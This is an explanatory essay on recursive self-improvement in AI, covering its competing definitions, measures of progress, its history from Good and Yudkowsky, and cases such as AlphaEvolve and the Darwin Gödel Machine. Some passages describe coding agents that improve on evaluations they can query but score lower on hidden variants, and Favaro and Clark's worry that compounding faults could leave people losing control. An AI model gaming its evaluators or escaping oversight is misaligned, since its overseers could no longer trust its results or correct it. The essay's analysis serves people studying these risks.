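# Recursive Self-Improvement in AI as a Matter of Degree: Definitions, Tests and Measures

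## How AI systems come to take part in building AI

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Writers on AI began using the phrase in the early 2000s for a hypothetical machine that would redesign itself. By 2026, AI companies were applying it to their own daily work, in which language models write much of the software used to build the next models. People disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Some count any contribution, while others count only a system that builds its successor alone.

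AI research and development (AI R and D) covers everything it takes to produce a new model, from the first idea to the last test. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do this for frontier models, the most capable of their time. They need skilled people, data, and compute, meaning the processing power of specialised chips. Some of the compute goes to experiments and some to training the final model, and the split between the two is important.

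### One development cycle

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to set out the tasks involved in AI research and development. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to use here (one task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, arranged in six phases that follow the research cycle. The description below covers the same work more simply.

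A cycle begins with an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the design of the network. Somebody has to decide which ideas to test. AI models can suggest ideas, and in April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which its agents (models that act on their own through software tools) devised every experiment on a research problem that people had chosen. But people keep their clearest lead in choosing the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, is far behind skilled staff in choosing goals.

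The idea then has to be turned into code. Training a large model requires software that spreads the work over many chips, and data pipelines, which are programs that collect, filter and format the training data. AI began helping with this work early, and Favaro and Clark describe how that happened at Anthropic. Staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, though that figure is a poor measure of how much Claude contributed to progress.

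Models also supply some of the training data. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate route to self-improvement, because a system's training data can improve while its design stays the same. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself. They think it plausible that something similar already happens with language models, whose long written reasoning can serve as training data for the next generation.

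AI companies test an idea on small models, and then on somewhat larger ones, before committing to it, because a technique that helps at one size may do nothing at another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites this testing as one reason experiments use most of the compute at AI companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These estimates have wide error bars and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account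 for a larger share of the computation. Even so, most of the money is spent on finding out what works, and an AI system that writes experiment code in minutes still has to wait for chips to run it.

Researchers were automating the experiments themselves before modern chatbots existed. Genewein and colleagues give as examples neural architecture search, in which a program tries out network designs, and automated tuning of training settings. Today's agents do this more flexibly. Given a training program and a target, they rewrite the code, run it, measure the result and try again.

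Next comes the main training run. In pretraining, a network learns to predict a vast body of human-made text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its behaviour is adjusted according to how each attempt scores. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to use more compute than pretraining. Staff watch the run for weeks to catch faults and keep the machines busy, and AI helps with this work too. In one case that Favaro and Clark describe, a routine software upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. The company estimated that the same work would take a person two to three days.

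Developers evaluate the new model to find out whether it is better and whether it is safe to release. They run it through benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and increasingly use other models as graders. At Anthropic, a Claude model judges whether coding sessions succeeded, and another reviews proposed code changes for bugs. Evaluation could be the hardest step to hand over to AI. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement might stall or degenerate if reliable ways of judging results do not grow as fast as the number of results.

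Last, the company adds the successful changes to the recipe for its successor model. Once trained, that model replaces the old one as the tool staff use, so the next cycle starts with a better assistant than the last one did. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

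### What makes a feedback loop

The AI development cycle is a feedback loop because its output today becomes an input tomorrow. Little follows from that alone. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, explained why with a story about money.

A man earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. Told of the wonders of compound interest, he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. His past earnings have now raised his earning power, so he thinks he has a feedback loop. But his total earnings after *t* years have only gone from 100,000 × *t* to 100,500 × *t*, a straight line that is very slightly steeper. Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. Each year the sum grows by 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, of whatever it has become by then:

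dy/dt = 0.04y, which gives y = 100,000 × e^(0.04t)

After thirty years he has about $332,000, and after another thirty about $1.1 million. The curve has changed its shape.

Yudkowsky tests for a real loop by imagining that a person unexpectedly receives $10,000 and asking whether his rate of earning changes. If he holds one bond and reinvests nothing, the rate stays the same. If he habitually reinvests half of what comes in, the rate rises. If he reinvests a tenth of one percent, a loop exists, but almost anything else in his life will matter more. A compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, is like the single bond. It can optimise itself and run faster from then on, but doing so again brings no further improvement.

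In the discussion below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson correctly objected that factors can reinforce one another in a circle without growth ever speeding up. Yudkowsky conceded in reply that a loop with poor returns can end up slower than the process it replaced. For AI, the possibilities range from better models speeding up research a little, once, to speeding it up by more each time. Good ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and progress will accelerate only if the loop more than makes up for that.

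### Three ways to measure progress

To see whether anything is accelerating one needs a quantity to watch, and three come up again and again.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program that made a breakthrough in recognising photographs in 2012, fell by a factor of about three per year. At that rate, a training run that costs $9 million today would cost $1 million in two years on the same chips. For recent language models, they cite an estimate of a factor of about six per year. Most of the gain came from many small changes, with few breakthroughs.

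Gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply with the other sources of growth. By the same report's figures, each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar and companies spend about 2.5 times as much. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms, this increases "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). Algorithmic efficiency gets special attention in the debate because it is the factor that AI can improve through research alone, without new factories or investors.

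A capability index measures the models themselves. A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because it can't be used to distinguish between models once they score near 100%, and a test hard enough for today's models would have given every older one a zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a way to combine benchmarks. Many models have taken several tests, so the results overlap, and a statistical model can use the overlaps to place all models and tests on one scale of capability and difficulty. Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its units are arbitrary, fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The rate at which scores rise is more informative than the scores themselves. If the best models start to gain more points per year than before, progress has sped up. However, developers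 can train towards popular benchmarks, which inflates a score, and a model that excels in one narrow field may score low.

The third measure uses human working time as its unit. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, pays skilled professionals to complete well over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example,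 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, but it always solved roughly a third of the tasks of around that length and always failed another third.

Time horizons have grown rapidly. Favaro and Clark give about four minutes for the best Claude model of March 2024 and twelve hours for its successor two years later. But in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set contains too few tasks that long, so the measure is of little use for the strongest models released since. The estimates had already become less robust by then. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and those for early models by less.

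None of these quantities shows whether people or AI systems did the work. Efficiency can rise because a company hired more people or bought more chips for experiments, and a model can score well on tests even if its developer hasn't used it for anything. Epoch AI adds that the tasks used to measure the time horizon are far tidier than real research. An agent that can fine-tune a small language model may still be unable to run five projects at once in a million lines of code when it is unclear what would count as success.

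### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine can be put to work "designing an even better machine", and that an explosion will then occur. He gave an argument for this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial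 Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints this condition.

Yudkowsky later called this process "recursive self-enhancement" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and "recursive self-improvement" in the abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that is good at improving other processes and is then turned on itself should either level off or explode, and is very unlikely to move at anything like a human pace. Companies now report progress at closer to a human pace, with people still involved, a case his prediction did not address.

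*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms used in more than two dozen publications since Good. Most of them never caught on, but "recursive self-improvement" did, and in 2026 it moved from essays and forecasts into company documents, including Anthropic's. By September, as ABC News noted, the leading companies were all talking about it but did not all mean the same thing by it.

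Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, so he didn't need to ask how much of the design work it did. In 2026, AI systems write most of the code at some companies but choose few of the goals. If AI's share of the work can range from none to all, which part of that range should "recursive self-improvement" refer to, and what can anyone measure to tell where a company falls within it?

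## Three definitions in use: any feedback, self-sustaining acceleration, full autonomy

People who use the term "recursive self-improvement" agree that it involves feedback in which AI models' abilities affect how AI models improve. In a 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham distinguish three positions on what counts. Some people count any such feedback, some count it only if it is strong enough for progress to speed up by itself, and some count it only if AI does all the work of improving AI without people. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening there.

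### Any feedback

Under the widest definition, recursive self-improvement occurs when AI contributes anything to making better AI, which then contributes in turn. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term this way on his blog, defining it as "when AI systems help train their successors". Whitfill and Cunningham attribute the wide sense to Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and "Patel", presumably the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.

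On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, whether a million copies of an AI as capable as Karpathy would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy thought so, but called it "business as usual", since "we've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time". He gave the Industrial Revolution and compilers as examples, and said he doesn't see AI as a distinct technology.

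Musk's company xAI develops the Grok models. In *Elon Musk*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, the host asked him whether Grok was improving itself recursively. Musk answered that "we've been in recursive improvement for a while", then asked whether the host meant without a human in the loop. He said Grok was not yet doing so in that narrower sense. He said each model builds the next "to a large degree", and he expected full automation by the end of 2027 at the latest.

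Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the wide definition could apply to almost any technology in human history. Smiths, for example, used iron tools to make better iron tools. Karpathy would accept this, because his point is that AI is continuous with older technology, but under this definition an announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun contains no news. Yudkowsky used Karpathy's example, the compiler, to illustrate a loop that gives one improvement and then stops. Anyone who counts compilers as recursive self-improvement therefore needs another way to distinguish a one-time gain from one that grows.

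A defender of the wide definition can answer that it is only a starting point, and that the useful question is how much feedback there is. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* argues this way. The commenter calls it an early, partial form of the process when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes most of the code that improves Claude Code, and asks how small the human role must become before it fully counts. This approach works well enough if everyone states the amount of feedback. But people usually want to know whether recursive self-improvement has started, and a definition that covers any amount of feedback can't be used to identify an event that either has or hasn't happened.

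### Feedback that makes progress accelerate

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, uses a much stricter definition. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he describes recursive self-improvement as a process in which AI improves itself and the improved version then does so more efficiently, up to an intelligence explosion. He sets three conditions. The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models. It must amplify itself, so that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert thinks AI development won't meet these conditions, and he calls what he expects instead "lossy self-improvement".

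Whitfill and Cunningham classify Lambert's definition as one based on super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate itself rises. That fits his second and third conditions, but the first is about closure, which brings him closer to the people who define the term by autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration separately, calling it self-sustaining if technology grows at a faster rate when its level is higher, while outside inputs such as staff stay the same. A company would meet this definition if its models improved by 50% in one year and 60% in the next, with the same people and chips, and the better models caused the increase. Steady improvement of 50% a year would not qualify, even though it is exponential and very fast.

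Self-sustaining acceleration is hard to detect in time. Lambert writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential", meaning that an S-shaped curve looks explosive until it bends. A burst of progress could also come from growing inputs. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues have staff numbers at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold. By the time there is a long enough run of data to rule out these causes, much of the acceleration's effect would already have happened.

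They propose measuring how much more research gets done when models improve, and how much better models become when more research gets done, without waiting for acceleration to appear. If these two links in the loop are strong enough together, acceleration should follow, and their strength can be tracked from year to year. Their first calculation, from thin data, puts the combined strength below the threshold for acceleration but rising.

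This gives an earlier but uncertain warning, because the feedback can weaken again. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels now use 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double that figure, and a spurt of progress that depends on improving kernels will end there.

### A system that builds its successor

The strictest definition in common use comes from the June 2026 essay for Anthropic by Favaro and Clark. They reserve the term for "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and say that Anthropic has not reached that point. They don't quite keep to this definition, since they later write of "full recursive self-improvement", which suggests that there is a partial kind.

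In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase "no-human-involved AI R&D" for the strict definition in his newsletter, *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). The same week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on the research agenda of Anthropic's institute and applied "recursive self-improvement" to AI that merely helps to speed up AI research. In June, *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026) separated two senses of the term. The "maximalist" sense requires an AI system that can autonomously design its own successor, and Clark put the chance of that by the end of 2028 at 60%. The "prosaic" sense is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves", which Clark argued had already started at Anthropic, though he granted that the evidence was not conclusive.

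The prosaic sense falls between any feedback and self-sustaining acceleration. "Compounding" requires gains that build on earlier gains, which a compiler doesn't provide. But gains can compound at a constant rate, and they can do so while the company keeps hiring and buying chips. Clark's main evidence is an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic adds to its codebase. This is good evidence that work has sped up, but it shows compounding only if the extra code also made the next models better at producing such gains, which a line count doesn't measure.

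Because the term has several definitions, claims that seem to contradict each other may both be true. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, but also called the potential for it distant. Both can be right, because the article was referring to systems that oversee and engineer their own improvement indefinitely. A researcher named Yang draws a similar line in Der Spiegel (2026), saying that AI-written code helps the individual developer but is not yet real recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

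The strict definition may leave out very large changes. The best evidence for this objection comes from Favaro and Clark themselves, who describe scenarios that would not count as recursive self-improvement under their own definition. In one, Claude never learns to choose good research directions. People then spend most of their time on the small share of the work that sets direction, each of them steers far more work than before, and progress still compounds. In the future that Favaro and Clark consider most likely, people keep setting goals and judging results, yet a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The same capacity could let a government put a whole population under surveillance.

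Favaro and Clark still have a reason to care about the last step, full autonomy. Once AI systems build their successors unaided, the pace depends mainly on compute, and people move from doing the work to checking it. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. Favaro and Clark worry that such faults could compound as each model builds the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. While people still choose the goals, they have regular chances to notice problems. These concerns strongly support having a name for full autonomy, but they give less reason to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for it, because readers may then conclude that nothing important happens earlier.

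### Autonomy and acceleration can come apart

Neither of the two stricter definitions implies the other. For example, a system can be fully autonomous while its progress slows down. A model might build its successor with no human help, and each successor might work twice as fast as the one before. But if easy ideas run out, so that each doubling of speed takes three times as much work as the last, then each doubling takes one and a half times as long. If the first takes a month, the second takes a month and a half, the third two and a quarter months, and the tenth more than three years.

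Progress can accelerate even when people take part in every cycle. In this example, a team of fixed size chooses every experiment and the models carry them out, so the team gets through twice as much work with each new model. This time each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the last. The first doubling again takes a month, the second about three weeks and the third about seventeen days. The acceleration can't continue indefinitely, because choosing experiments also takes time and will eventually fill most of the schedule, but a great deal could happen before then.

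A strong enough economic loop could drive an acceleration without AI doing any research. Better models earn more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips train better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to a later version of their model and note that it already operates inside individual AI companies. Chips would then count as a product of the loop rather than an outside input, so whether an acceleration is self-sustaining depends partly on what one counts as part of the system.

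Anything that meets either of the stricter definitions normally meets the wide one too, because a model that builds its successor is contributing to better AI. Favaro and Clark's wording allows a technical exception, because it requires only that a system be *capable* of building its successor. A company could own such a system and never use it for that, perhaps because the law forbids it.

### The gap in Good's argument

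The same distinction shows a gap in Good's argument, which started the discussion. He held that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. But whether an explosion follows depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they come, which his premises don't address.

Suppose that the first ultraintelligent machine designs one that is 10% better, that machine designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving forever. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

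To rule this out, Good needed a premise about returns. Cunningham's survey of definitions includes such a premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2010 "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, the gains can't dwindle as they do in the example, but it is an empirical claim and could be false. Cunningham and colleagues cite work finding that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. Cunningham's survey also quotes the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who concluded in 2023 that automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own.

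AI differs from those fields in one way that supports Good's view. A better model can be a better AI researcher, whereas better wheat can't do research on breeding wheat. This gives AI a feedback loop that agriculture never had, though the difference doesn't show how strong the loop is.

Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be "left far behind" does not require an intelligence explosion. His machine far surpasses every human being from the start, so the conclusion would hold even if the machine had no successor.

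### Whose self?

The word "self" is as ambiguous as "recursive". Early writers had in mind a single program that changes itself. In 2007 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and makes changes to itself, and Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding and self-modification. Cunningham quotes both. Language models in 2026 mostly help build a successor instead, as when Claude writes code to train the next Claude but is not itself changed.

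The LessWrong post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* mainly distinguishes an "easy" version from a "hard" one. In the easy version, AI systems replace all human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be an example. This version is roughly what Clark calls "maximalist". In the hard version, an AI changes its own design and becomes more efficient, while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. GPT-5 would do this if it turned itself into something else without losing any stored information. Another example, which the post's author calls completely unrealistic, is a language model that swaps one type of component in its network for another without damaging itself. The author suspects that neural networks may be unable to achieve the hard version at all.

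The difference affects the risks. A model that trains a successor faces the same problem people face when they build AI, which is that the new system's goals may differ from its own. The post suggests that such a model might therefore help people slow AI development until somebody solves the problem. In the hard version there is no successor, and the post concludes that there is no danger of misalignment. This follows only because the post stipulates that the goals survive the rewrite unchanged, which a real system would have to find some way to ensure.

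Musk's description and Favaro and Clark's talk of successors both fit if the self is a line of models, each helping to make the next. Clark's prosaic sense needs a larger self. Clark writes of self-improvement "at the level of a lab", which makes the self a company, including its staff, models and machines. This matches how the work is done, but it also makes the term easier to satisfy, because any business that reinvests its profits in better equipment improves itself in much the same way. The self can also be larger than a company. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one explosion that would probably involve the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and a "full-stack" one that would involve the wider industrial base.

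Whether a procedure like Karpathy's autoresearch project counts as self-improvement depends on whether the "self" is a program, a line of successive models or a company. In the project, an AI agent adjusts the training code and starting settings of a different and much smaller model (Fortune, 2026). No program rewrites itself, and the small model doesn't go on to replace the agent, so there is no line of successors either. But a company that ran the same procedure and put what it learned into its next large model would be improving itself, and Karpathy expects every leading lab to do so.

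### Four terms in place of one

Cunningham and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" in the title of their paper but avoid it as a technical term. They write that people use it inconsistently and often confuse it with related ideas, for instance by assuming that fully automated research must lead to acceleration. They define four terms to distinguish these ideas.

| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues | What it leaves open |
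|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | A system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow | How strong the effect is; most technologies qualify |
| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether anyone actually uses it in place of people |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is sufficient to speed up progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs | How long the acceleration lasts |
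| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Where physical limits would stop the process |

R&D automatability comes closest to Favaro and Clark's definition but adds a condition about price. An AI system that matched human researchers at ten times their cost would not meet that condition. Its makers might still worry about losing control of it, so the economic definition doesn't fully replace the one about autonomy.

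This definition of an intelligence explosion is stricter than most people's. In the earlier example of the fixed team, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the times add up to four months. On paper, the models double infinitely many times before the four months are over, which no real process does. Other writers use the term for less extreme growth. According to Cunningham's survey, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used "software intelligence explosion" in 2025 to mean several years of AI progress compressed into one, which could transform an industry without approaching infinite growth.

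None of the four terms measures how much of the research AI is doing. Automatability is all or nothing, and something as minor as a compiler can count as a feedback loop.

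## Tests that separate a productivity tool from a self-improving system

In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed three levels of self-improvement, summarised in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). At the lowest level, self-modification, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better at anything. Polymorphic viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to escape detection. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its task but its method of improving stays the same, so its gains eventually shrink. Neural architecture search is an example. In strong recursive self-improvement, the system also gets better at improving. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current language models and agents at the weak level, and write that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

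A scale that puts almost everything at one level is of limited use because it gives the same grade to a chatbot that revises a draft and to an agent that spends weeks training another model. Two surveys allow finer distinctions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort 1,250 papers by what improves (a system's behaviour in use, its trained weights, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process as a whole) and by how far the loop runs without people. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose survey has the same main title, compare methods by the quality of their evidence, including whether researchers tested the result independently, controlled for resources and ran several rounds.

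Yampolskiy's levels and the two surveys suggest five questions to put to any system. Each has a range of answers.

### The five tests

*Does the output improve AI itself?* A model that drafts legal letters doesn't improve AI, except by earning money for its developer. A faster chip helps AI along with everything else that runs on chips. A better training method helps AI directly, and researchers have begun to measure how well agents do this kind of work. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), an agent receives a working system for training or running models and has to make it faster on a fixed workload, while an independent checker confirms that quality hasn't dropped. A good score shows that an agent can do such work, but not that any company relies on agents to do it.

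*Does the gain persist into the successor?* A chatbot's correction to its own answer is lost when the conversation ends. A saved note or skill lasts longer, and a change to the training recipe can benefit every later model. The definition of recursive self-improvement in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires the system to retain its modifications and use the revised version in later rounds. Errors persist too. Chen and colleagues point out that a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to every agent that loads it, while a bad answer disappears with the session.

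*Does it raise the ability to make further gains?* Yampolskiy uses this test to distinguish weak from strong self-improvement. A new model may be much better at chemistry but no better at AI research. The possible answers range from no effect, to a plausible but untested effect, to an effect shown in a controlled comparison.

*Who proposes, judges and adopts the change?* Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loop closure. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the results and control deployment. In the third, the system does everything without human review. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall in the second group. It helps to ask about proposing, judging and adopting separately, because a system can take over one while people still do the others.

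Of the three, judging matters most, because the judge defines what counts as an improvement. Chen and colleagues rank judges from formal proof checkers at the top, through software tests and trained grading models, to a model's confidence in its own answer at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement has worked best with judges near the top. Most researchers have worked on tasks where results are easy to check. Of the 45 systems that Tan, Sun and colleagues review in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69% improved against a target that a machine could verify, such as a test suite or an answer key.

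Even a good evaluator becomes less reliable if the system can practise against it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated robotics benchmark in which coding agents improved on the evaluations they could query but scored 19 to 41 points lower, out of 100, on hidden variations of the same tasks. Independent testing, one of the standards that Wu and colleagues apply, is therefore important.

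*Does the loop continue for several rounds without levelling off?* From weakest to strongest, the possible results are a one-time gain, gains that shrink each round, steady gains, and gains that grow each round. The resources used in each round must be reported alongside its gain, because a developer who doubles the computing power every round can hide diminishing returns.

### Five cases

The simplest case is a compiler that compiles itself, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of a loop that stops. When programmers add an optimisation to its source code, the first pass produces a compiler that can apply the optimisation, the second produces one that also runs faster, and a third changes nothing. The compiler stays faster, but programmers have to supply any further improvement.

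Chip-design software has been part of a feedback loop for decades. Engineers use it to arrange the circuits of a new chip, and the finished chip later runs the next version of the software. Faster chips let the software try more layouts in the same time, so it can find better ones. But each round takes years and requires a factory, and people supply most of the new ideas.

A coding assistant at an AI company contributes much more directly to the next model. Its contribution persists only if its code is used in something the successor depends on, such as the training software, and not just in the company's billing page. The successor is then a better assistant, so the ability to make further gains probably increases. The size of that increase depends on how much faster the assistant makes the staff, which is hard to measure.

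AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write variants of a program, scores each variant automatically and builds on the best. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development. Its best-known result is a faster kernel for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the work in training a neural network. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve made this kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's program variants, so the system helped to train successors to the models it runs on.

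The loop exists, but it is very weak. If Google used the whole 1% saving to run AlphaEvolve more, and a 1% larger search found 1% larger savings, the next round would save 1.01% instead of 1%. AlphaEvolve has also improved data-centre scheduling and simplified circuits in Google's AI chips, so its total contribution is larger than the kernel alone. But these are separate gains on targets that people chose, and no published evidence shows that one of them helped AlphaEvolve find the next.

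The Darwin Gödel Machine is the case built most deliberately for recursion. It takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin version relies on tests. It starts from one coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. An agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the system keeps the agents it generates in an archive that grows into a tree. A later step can return to an older branch, so one bad change doesn't end the search.

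Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the system with the University of British Columbia, says that the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, more than doubled, rising by 30 percentage points. The agents edited the code around the language model but never retrained the model. People had chosen the benchmark, the rules for picking which agent to modify next, and the rules for keeping the result, and these also stayed fixed.

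| Case | Improves AI itself? | Persists into the successor? | Raises the ability to make further gains? | Who proposes, judges and adopts? | Continues over several rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that compiles itself | Slightly, as it does all software | Yes | No; it only compiles faster | People do all three | No; one gain per new optimisation |
| Chip-design software | Indirectly, through faster chips | Yes | A little; it can try more layouts | Software proposes layouts; engineers judge and adopt | Yes, but people and factories drive it |
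| Coding assistant at an AI company | Yes, where its code serves AI research | Partly | Probably; the size is uncertain | Assistant proposes code; people set goals and decide what to adopt | Several model generations so far; trend unclear |
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini training | Yes; 1% less training time | Yes | Barely | System proposes; automatic tests judge; people choose targets and adopt | Several separate gains; no chain shown |
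| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, but only its own agents | Yes, through the archive | Yes, on coding benchmarks | Agents propose; a fixed benchmark judges; fixed rules adopt | Yes, within one experiment |

No case scores highest in every column, so adding up the grades would be a mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine does best on autonomy and on the ability to make further gains, but it has improved only a research prototype. The coding assistant leaves the important decisions to people, but it works on the models that millions of people will use next. Who judges and adopts changes is the first thing to check when assessing the risk of losing control of AI development. The columns on further gains and repeated rounds are more useful for forecasting the pace of progress.

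### Why repeated optimisation is not recursion

A fixed routine can improve something a thousand times without getting better at improving it. Luo and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to the arm's training data is a repair that makes the arm better. A rule determines which failed grasps are corrected, and a better rule makes the arm learn faster from the same number of failures. Whoever revises the rule is the improver. The arm can improve for years under one rule, and the improver can revise the rule many times without learning anything from the revisions. Neither is recursive, because recursion requires the improver to get better as well and then use what it has gained to improve itself.

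AI companies may already have a version of this problem. Chen and colleagues cite a diagnosis of "scientific amnesia" in industrial training pipelines. The model kept what it had learned from one retraining campaign to the next, but knowledge of how to run the campaigns better did not accumulate.

Repeated optimisation is easily mistaken for recursion, as a well-documented experiment from 2026 shows. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. An inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the inner agent's grade on hidden data. Every version has the same spending limit per task. In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner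 agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a commercial agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

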